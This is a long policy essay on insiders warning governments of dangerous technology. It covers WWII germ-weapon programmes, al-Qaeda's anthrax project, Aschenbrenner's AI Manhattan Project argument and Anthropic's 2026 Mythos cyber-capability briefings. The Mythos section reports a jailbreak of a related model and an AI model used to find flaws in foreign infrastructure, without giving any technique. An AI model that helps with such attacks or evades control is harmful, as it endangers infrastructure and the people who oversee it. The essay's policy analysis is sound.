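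The committee conceded that only experience could settle whether germ weapons were any use. It thought it wise to assume that a nation at war would vigorously use any method that seemed to offer an advantage, and therefore to study germ warfare from every angle. This argument doesn't depend on any information about Germany or Japan, so reassuring information about them would not refute it. Anyone could make the same argument about almost any weapon and almost any enemy.

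Stimson passed the warning to President Roosevelt on 29 April 1942. He wrote that the most urgent danger was an attack on American cattle with rinderpest, a viral disease. He called biological warfare "dirty business" but thought the country had to be prepared. He suggested giving the work to a civilian agency, partly to keep the public from worrying that the War Department might be planning to use the weapon offensively. In the same paragraph, he explained that the work would produce offensive knowledge, because nobody could prepare a proper defence without thoroughly studying attack. He also didn't rule out reprisals.

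Roosevelt approved the proposal verbally on 15 May. The new agency, the War Research Service, was part of the Federal Security Agency. Its director, Merck, was responsible for defending the country and for developing "practicable retaliatory offensive measures".

In the spring of 1943 the germ weapons work got its own site at Camp Detrick, an Army airfield in Maryland. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by the spring of 1944 Churchill was asking the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs to use if Hitler attacked Britain with germs first.

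### What the Germans were doing

Germany was doing very little work on germ weapons. Davison relies on the historian Erhard Geissler, who found that it was "sporadic, incomplete and largely unsupported by the leadership". Germany opened its first germ warfare laboratories in 1940, and in 1942 Hitler prohibited everything except defensive research. Some scientists did offensive work while presenting it as defensive, including trials of spraying foot-and-mouth virus from the air, but Geissler does not think this amounted to an offensive programme.

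In 2014 a researcher named Reinhardt disagreed, arguing that an SS institute at Dachau had looked into using malaria mosquitoes as weapons. He told National Geographic (2014) that any surviving evidence was probably the least incriminating. The editor who oversaw Geissler's study rejects Reinhardt's argument in The Trench's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons*. Even if Reinhardt is right, an institute studying mosquitoes falls far short of the threat Banting described.

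Some of the German work was a response to the Allies. France had started a germ weapons programme in 1922, largely because of intelligence about Germany. After Germany defeated France in 1940, the German bacteriologist Heinrich Kliewe read the captured French research and became convinced that germ warfare was viable. Davison counts intelligence about Britain, Canada, the United States and others among the main reasons for Germany's wartime research. In September 1943, according to a trial transcript held by Harvard Law School, someone in the German high command asked what protection there was against a bacteriological attack.

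Japan did have a programme, which involved more than 10,000 people and killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. From 1939 to 1942 its scientists spread plague, cholera and other diseases in China. Carus writes that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese. Banting was right that an enemy might use disease as a weapon, but he was wrong about which enemy would do it.

In January 1946, a newspaper archived on Papers Past gave the public a simpler account. Under the headline "Germ Warfare" and the line "Nazi plans revealed", it reported that the Allies had developed defences because enemy scientists were secretly mobilising germs, and that these defences could serve as weapons "if necessary".

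### Where defence became offence

The demand for a capacity to retaliate turned the defensive programme into an offensive one, before the work at Gruinard and before the factory began making cattle cakes. Banting asked for this capacity in his report, and Hankey did so in his request to Churchill. A country that promises to answer a germ attack in kind has to choose a germ, test it on animals, find a way to deliver it and make a lot of it. Fildes's team did all of this without anyone having to abandon the original purpose.

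Scientists can warn of a threat and recommend only defensive measures. In December 1941 the American committee, after talking with its Canadian counterpart, recommended steps to keep certain livestock diseases out of North America and research on vaccines against them. The two governments set up a joint commission to do this work. *Britain and Biological Warfare* (2022), a review of Brian Balmer's history of the British programme, points out that fear of germ attack also helped to create Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, a network for dealing with outbreaks of disease. These measures were useful whether or not the Germans attacked.

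An insider can't rely on a narrower request to prevent offensive work, though. Stimson's most urgent worry was about cattle, but his letter still led to an agency with an offensive job because he believed that defenders have to study attack. Defenders do need to understand a weapon before they can test a vaccine or a gas mask against it, but they can learn how anthrax spreads without making five million doses of it for German cattle. The researcher with the power-station model faces the same difficulty. A government has to know how the model breaks in before it can patch the flaws, but it doesn't have to keep a list of foreign power stations to attack.

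The British work also continued after its justification had gone. *Biological Weapons Testing at Porton Down* dates the peak of the programme to between 1947 and 1955, when scientists exposed thousands of animals to anthrax, plague and other diseases in trials at sea. Britain then gradually moved away from offensive work, and the review of Balmer's book describes considerable ambivalence about it. Poor funding and repeated delays over approval seem to have contributed to the shift.

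### Did the preparations do any good?

The best argument for the Allied programmes is deterrence. Germany had the most advanced chemical weapons of the war but never used them in battle, mostly because Hitler's advisers were certain that Britain and the United States could retaliate in kind, according to a history published by ABC-CLIO. If the threat of retaliation deterred gas attacks, it might also have deterred germ attacks.

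The evidence for deterrence is much weaker for germ weapons. Scientific American's *The Nazis’ Biowarfare Program at Dachau* describes Hitler's reasons for refusing a programme as not entirely clear, and mentions speculation about his own gassing in the First World War and a phobia of microbes. The Allies also kept their germ weapons secret, and a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. German intelligence did pick up reports of Allied research, but Davison describes these as leading to more German research. The Allies also might not have limited themselves to retaliation. Schmidt, in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, argues that historians have not fully acknowledged how close the Allies came to launching a full-scale chemical attack.

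Another defence of Banting is that the programmes would have happened without him. France, the Soviet Union and Japan had all started theirs before he wrote to anyone, and Britain had its subcommittee by 1936. According to a chronology by Merck, listed by the University of Oxford, American war planners asked for advice about germ warfare on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. Banting's warnings therefore probably made little difference in the United States and a modest difference in Britain. They mattered more in Canada, where officials were uninterested and it took a famous scientist several years to persuade them.

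This makes Banting's case better evidence about acceleration than Einstein's letter in one respect, because what the warning added is fairly easy to see in Canada. It is also a smaller case, since Canada's early experiments were limited and the weapons Britain built in bulk came from Fildes's laboratory.

### The al-Qaeda message

Public warnings could also encourage interest in germ weapons, so these events do not show that Banting should have gone to the newspapers. Steed went to the press, and his article set off experiments in Paris and an inquiry in London. The Geneva Protocol, also public, encouraged Japan's interest in germ weapons because some Japanese took the ban as confirmation that the weapons were useful.

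A more recent example comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent a message to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked these very dangerous weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept worrying aloud that anyone could make them simply, from materials that were easy to get. The following month he and Atef started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

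The message reached the public through Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter who bought two computers in Kabul in 2001. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the seller claimed that they had been stolen from Atef's office. In Cullison's account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), the desktop computer was taken from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, and al-Zawahiri had been its main user. It held nearly a thousand documents. The computers therefore passed through a thief and a dealer before Cullison bought them, but documents that investigators later found near Kandahar, including letters to al-Zawahiri from a Pakistani microbiologist, confirm that the programme existed.

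The message doesn't identify the warnings that caught al-Zawahiri's attention. One candidate is a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US secretary of defense, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of this was allegedly found in Afghanistan. But George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests other motives, such as frustration with a nuclear programme that was making no progress. Al-Zawahiri was also writing to propose a project to a colleague, and may not have been trying to explain exactly where the idea came from.

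The programme did not get very far either. The microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was still working in Kandahar when the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory in late 2001. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the work was further along than intelligence agencies had thought, but it led to no attack.

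The claim that germ weapons were easy to make seems to have attracted al-Zawahiri, and it turned out to be the least accurate part of the warnings. Someone alerting the public to the same danger could have left that claim out and lost very little. It would also have helped if officials had been more careful, since Cohen was a cabinet member and not a scientist who had gone to the press. An insider who reports in confidence cannot control whether a minister later repeats the most frightening part on television.

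## Leopold Aschenbrenner's warnings and the calls for an AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner warned twice that China could steal American AI. He wrote the first warning in 2023 for people inside OpenAI, where he worked on how to control future AI systems. The second was a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. Within a year and a half of the essay, a congressional commission, the energy secretary and the president had all compared AI development to the Manhattan Project.

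Aschenbrenner's first warning went to colleagues, managers and board members, and his second was a public essay, so neither was a confidential report to a government. But many officials read the essay, which warned them about both a foreign rival and a danger that every country shares. Their later actions are some evidence about which of these two threats prompts a government to act.

### The memo and the dismissal

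In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that his memo called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithms. The colleagues and managers who read it mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed management about security. Human resources then gave him a formal warning, and by his account, someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

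The incident hasn't been publicly identified. A New York Times story, which The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), linked the memo to a breach in early 2023. A hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. Executives told staff but not the FBI, and didn't consider the breach a national security threat because they thought the hacker was a private individual. But according to CryptoSlate, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had told its board about this breach before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, the incident that followed his memo was a different one.

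OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for alleged leaking, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, as staff often did. When he asked what was confidential in it, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He also says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't already had one over the memo. Bourgeois said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims.

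Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have welcomed his concerns and still objected to his taking them to the board. Nearly all the detail comes from Aschenbrenner, and nobody has published the documents that would settle the matter. He admits he could have been more diplomatic.

Aschenbrenner also says that a company lawyer asked him whether the government should be involved in AGI, and that OpenAI held it against him that he had talked to outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. If he is right, an insider thinking of approaching the government can get into trouble for discussing its role before reporting anything to it.

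### What the essay argued

In the 165-page *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extended trends in computing power and algorithms to predict AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, soon afterwards. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argues that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and that no company could be trusted with it.

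Aschenbrenner thought that a company probably couldn't withstand the full force of Chinese espionage without the state's help in vetting staff, monitoring them and guarding data centres. He also worried that competing companies might rush through the period when AI systems improve themselves, although nobody yet knew how to control the resulting systems. And he thought it absurd to let a chief executive or a nonprofit board command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

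Aschenbrenner connects theft to loss of control. He wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to "spend some of our lead" on safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when test results were ambiguous. It can't do that if China has already stolen the model. A theft that shrinks the lead also makes a disaster more likely in the race model described earlier.

He therefore expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It might not involve state ownership, and the companies might instead merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Department of Defense as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, while Congress provided trillions of dollars. That would still be nationalization in the sense that the government would have effective control. Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also called the project the only sane option and wrote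 that if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better", which is hard to read as anything but a recommendation. He conceded that he wasn't confident a government would run the project well.

Aschenbrenner also wanted democracies to offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects to build it and accepted safety commitments. He hoped this would weaken the incentive to race. But he wanted the United States and its allies to make the offer while they were ahead, after bringing together their best scientists and every chip they could find.

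Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that many AI safety researchers felt Aschenbrenner's essay had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. They felt this partly because he launched a hedge fund at the same time to invest in companies that would gain from AI. A friend saw the fund as a way to earn credibility in finance. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, thought some general would read the essay and decide it "requires action". Aaronson later worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner didn't agree with them.

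### What Washington did next

Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly shared the essay, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it on social media. The essay therefore reached influential people, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what they did.

The first official proposal came five months later from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It specifically called for Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them ahead of other customers' orders. Neither measure dealt with theft or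 loss of control. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained his reasons to Axios (2025) without mentioning Aschenbrenner. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to detect it first. This reasoning, like that of the American germ warfare committee in 1942, allows no evidence to count as reassuring.

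Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). But the commission's full report, nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends racing to build it. Almost two years later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

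There is some indirect evidence that the essay influenced the commission. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which favours a national project, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. The timing also fits, since the commission finished its report four months after the essay came out. But a Politico essay had already called for a Manhattan Project in May 2023, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). A commission whose job is to study rivalry with China might well have made the same recommendation without Aschenbrenner. He probably made the idea easier to propose, but there is no direct evidence that he caused the proposal.

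Only the timing links Energy Secretary Chris Wright's remark to Aschenbrenner's warnings. On 28 February 2025, Wright visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory and, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, said that the United States had to win this race just as it had won the first. Oak Ridge had enriched uranium for the original Manhattan Project, so the comparison would have occurred to almost any speaker there. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stood beside Wright at the news conference.

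A month before the speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, which many people called a "Sputnik moment". A rival's public success is a more obvious reason for urgency than Aschenbrenner's essay from the previous summer.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The programme itself is much less dramatic. Beaumont (2025), in *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, describes a digital platform that brings the government's scientific data together, with companies and universities contributing AI and computing power. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to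 Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), sets the goal of doubling the productivity of American science.

The Genesis order aims at a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". It differs from the project Aschenbrenner predicted because no company had to merge with another or move its researchers to a secure site. Again, there is no sign that the essay influenced Genesis. The Department of Energy grew out of the Manhattan Project, so its officials had their own reason to use that name.

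Aschenbrenner expected the government project by 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call his prediction wrong. But so far officials have adopted the essay's emphasis on rivalry with China and its wartime comparison more readily than its plan for government control.

### Should a state run the project?

The risk of theft is the best argument for a state-led project, because a company may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service whose top priority is stealing a model. *America's Superintelligence Project* says it is almost certain that China has already penetrated every leading American lab.

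The government could take control without buying anyone out. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that under the Defense Production Act the president can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used these powers to monopolise the necessary computing could in effect ban everyone else from training frontier models. It could then slow the work down, since no domestic competitor could overtake it. The DX rating that the USCC wanted belongs to the same body of law, but the commission wanted to use it to speed the work up.

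*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues against an AI Manhattan Project on the grounds that China would try to stop an American bid for superintelligence that threatened its survival. China could spy on the project, hack its training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Since the United States could do the same to China, they expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They recommend that the United States prepare for that standoff, keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and compete with China in areas such as chip manufacturing.

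Aschenbrenner also expected sabotage and possibly open attack. He counted this as a reason for the project, because he thought only a government could defend the data centres. The disagreement is therefore about whether that defence would work, and whether a state project would frighten China more than the same research in private hands. A military programme whose stated aim is to win seems likely to frighten China more.

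One weakness of the standoff is that each state has to know roughly how close the other is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous, and that cooperation is achievable. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both hold, a rival about to lose the race has reason to start a war, and whoever builds the system has reason to fear losing control of it. Even a successful project would give a small group enough power to undermine liberal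 democracy.

On democracy, Aschenbrenner argues that the state has more checks on its power than a company has. He pointed out that the US military could already seize the country and doesn't. However, Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the president alone can order a nuclear launch, which is a reason to doubt that nuclear weapons are a good model. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Moving control of superintelligence from a chief executive to a president would make the person in control accountable to voters, which matters a great deal, but it could still leave the decision with one person.

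Gibbons also criticises the comparison because companies release general-purpose models to millions of people, and the harm comes from what some of those people do with them, whereas nobody releases a nuclear weapon to the public. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* asks how sensible a Manhattan Project for electricity or computers would sound. These objections are strong against a permanent state monopoly on AI but weaker against Aschenbrenner's proposal, in which the state controls only the first superintelligence and companies later develop civilian uses, as they did with nuclear power.

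Theft remains the hardest problem for the critics, because if the labs are as easy to steal from as Aschenbrenner claimed, leaving them alone is dangerous too. But the government could help companies with vetting, intelligence and physical security without merging them or telling them to race.

### A rival or a shared danger?

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a *trust dilemma*. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, racing isn't always the better choice. Each side would most like nobody to race, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. The numbers below are invented, and show how good each outcome is for one state:

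| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/2, so the state holds back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

An insider who warns that the rival is racing lowers *p*. If officials' estimate falls from 60% to 40%, they switch from restraint to racing. A warning about loss of control instead changes the payoffs. Suppose it makes every outcome in which either country races worse by one point, because a disaster would hurt both. Holding back is now worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2*p*, so the state holds back whenever *p* is above 1/3.

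*Situational Awareness* gave both warnings. Officials might have held back even with *p* at 40% if they had believed both, but they would race if they believed only the one about China.

Kuiken's interview with Axios suggests that he saw the issue roughly this way. Asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were risks to confront along the way, but his answer was mainly about who should own the system rather than whether anyone could control it.

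*Against Aschenbrenner* uses securitisation theory to explain why this might be a general pattern. According to the theory, something becomes a security issue when influential people persuade others that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures. They can present it as a threat to humanity or to one nation. Sears (2023) studied why great powers fail to deal with threats to all of humanity, and *Against Aschenbrenner* places Aschenbrenner's essay among the most dangerous kinds of account Sears examined, because the essay gives such priority to national security. It also argues that Aschenbrenner gave too little thought to a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation.

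The evidence from Washington is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The 2023 call for a Manhattan Project was about AI *safety*, and no commission is known to have adopted it, whereas the version about beating China became a top recommendation to Congress. But the comparison is significantly unfair, because the USCC, which made that recommendation, exists to study China and would naturally respond to a warning about China. A body responsible for preventing industrial accidents might have picked out the part about loss of control. A warning about a rival also doesn't have to end in a call to race. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses rivalry with China throughout but argues against an AI Manhattan Project.

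An insider who finds that a foreign state could steal a model has to mention that state in the report, but has more control over which remedy to ask for. Aschenbrenner's memo was about protecting weights and algorithms, which would preserve a lead without requiring anyone to speed up development, and he knew about OpenAI's security from working there. His essay's case for a national project depended much more on China's progress towards AGI, about which he had no comparable knowledge.

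## Anthropic's private briefings on Mythos in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, privately told senior US officials that Mythos, a model it had not yet released, would make large cyberattacks much more likely that year. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them with very little human help. This is the closest real case to the example of the researcher with the power-station model.

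The main difference is that the insider was the developer, which could choose when to warn officials and could offer them the model as well as a description of it. Anthropic also published its own warning within weeks, so anyone who reacted, in Washington or Beijing, may have been reacting to the private warning, the public one or the model.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with part of the government it was warning. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, Klare writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). A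 judge then blocked the designation while the case continued, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

The dispute makes almost everything that followed harder to interpret. An official who restricted Anthropic's models in June might have been afraid of them, angry about the contract, or both.

### From the briefings to the export letter

On 10 April, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier. Anthropic described briefing the government as a "priority from the start". According to Defense One (2026), the company discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with officials, including some at CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. These two offices were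 sensible recipients because they had the expertise to understand the briefings and do not conduct espionage.

By the end of March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had reported the private briefings, and Fortune had obtained an unpublished company blog post that called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". So before Anthropic announced anything, anyone in Beijing who followed the American press knew roughly what officials had heard.

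On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos and said that it would not release the model to the public. The main American steps after that were:

| Date (2026) | Step | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos to search for flaws; officials warn the big banks | Defence |
| By 19 April | The National Security Agency (NSA) is using Mythos | Defence, and reportedly militarization |
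| Early May | The White House considers reviewing new models and opposes wider access to Mythos | Restraint and control of access |
| 21 May | President Trump drops a review order hours before signing it | Retreat from restraint |
| 2 June | Trump signs a voluntary version with a shorter review | Defence and weak restraint |
| 5 June | Trump tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster | Acceleration and militarization |
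| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from Anthropic's newest models | Control of access |
| 26 June | The department lets trusted partners use one of them again | Looser control of access |

*Restraint* here means slowing or placing conditions on a model's development or release. *Control of access* means deciding who may use a model, which need not slow its developer's work on the next one. None of these steps stopped anyone from training a more powerful model.

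### A head start for defenders

The early response, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing, looked much like the scenario in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, in which officials and companies use a dangerous model to patch flaws before an adversary has a similar one. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organisations also got access. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By then Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

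The government acted quickly. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urgently met the heads of the largest US banks to make sure they knew about the risk and were defending their systems, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Officials also tested Mythos on classified government systems, where it found vulnerabilities before an enemy did, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. By early June Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in water and health care.

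It is harder to say how long a head start this gave defenders. Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that open-source and Chinese developers could catch up in 6 to 12 months, according to SecurityWeek. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Holding back a model gives defenders a head start only until another company releases a similar one.

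Part of the danger was already public. Nolan describes research by the security firm AISLE, which found that free, openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. AISLE had shown the models the specific code that contained the bugs, though, and finding that code among millions of lines takes most of the effort. Nolan also reports that some analysts dismissed the limited release as marketing, and that some open-source developers wanted every defender to have Mythos, not just Anthropic's chosen partners. The developers have a point, because a small company that wasn't invited would have to wait while its larger competitors patched. But a general release would have given the model to attackers on the same day as defenders.

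### The review order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order asking developers to test their models for safety and share the results. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". But in early May 2026, the White House was considering an order under which the government might review new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their new models.

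Officials who had mocked this kind of review 15 months earlier were now planning one. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to Mythos. Axios attributes it partly to GPT-5.5 and to Chinese laboratories that were catching up. Either way, the change is good evidence that news of a danger can make a sceptical government more cautious.

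The same officials wanted the model for themselves. When Anthropic planned to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds. It also worried that the company wouldn't have enough computing power left for government customers, which Anthropic denied.

*Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign the review order on 21 May. Hours before the ceremony, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar, told him that the order's 90-day review would slow American companies in the race with China, and he cancelled the signing.

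Trump signed the order on 2 June with a review of up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls it "scaled-back". But Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) and Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) both describe the text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. The main change seems to have been the length of the review. If so, fear of losing to China took up to 60 days off a review that was already voluntary for companies.

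The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defence. It sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find flaws and coordinate patches, and it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. A developer may give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence for new models.

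It also gives the NSA a central role. After a classified test of hacking ability, the agency's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so one of the officials who judge a model's danger also runs an agency with an obvious use for it. Developers can, however, negotiate limits on how the government uses a model they submit.

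### Faster adoption and the NSA

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum for the military and the intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it directs them to "accelerate AI adoption", bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, and build secure computing centres to run future systems. It also orders an updated policy on autonomy in weapons. The memorandum fits the definitions of acceleration and militarization more clearly than any other American step.

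Mythos was probably part of the reason for the Trump memorandum pushing national security agencies to move faster on AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) calls the model "a major driver" of government discussions about AI in cyber operations, and says the memorandum reflects a growing view in the White House that the agencies were too slow.

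However, the administration had been speeding up military AI well before the briefings. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 already described a race for global dominance, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The Pentagon dispute also clearly influenced the memorandum, which bars companies from disabling or modifying, without prior approval, any system that American forces depend on. The fact sheet also criticizes reliance on a single supplier. Officials would have had reason to write those parts even if nobody had warned them about a dangerous model.

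Klare rightly sees the June order and the memorandum as more cautious than the administration's earlier policy, because they add testing requirements and ban unlawful surveillance of Americans. But testing a system before soldiers rely on it mainly protects the soldiers and does little to reassure another country that fears the system.

Axios reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, was calling Anthropic a security risk. Axios didn't establish what the NSA was doing with the model, and other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems. But intelligence agencies had been interested in attack from the start. When the news broke, a person familiar with the thinking of several of them told Defense One that "they want secure code and to use AI to find network vulnerabilities as well".

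Semafor later reported briefly that the NSA appeared to be using Mythos for offensive hacking, but named no targets. The New York Times gave more detail in August, which *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) summarises for a Russian security news site. Unnamed sources said the NSA had permission to use versions of Mythos experimentally, to test American military networks and to look for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving up the model to unilateral disarmament.

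Anthropic briefed a cybersecurity agency and a testing centre on Mythos, and within weeks the NSA, a spy agency, was using the model. Someone worried about militarization would have predicted this. However, finding a weak point is different from attacking it, and nobody has publicly identified an attack in which the NSA used Mythos.

Another risk is that any flaws the NSA finds with Mythos and keeps secret could leak. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts believed the NSA had built. Nolan notes that some of the leaked code later went into WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history.

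### Amazon's warning and the export letter

In June, a second private warning had a much more direct effect. By then Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and ordinary customers could use Fable. A researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak that might let attackers use Fable. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the jailbreak.

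Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and they say it refused. On Friday 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

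The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic said it exposed a handful of minor flaws, which the government had known about before Fable came out and which other public models could also find. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its national security systems (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

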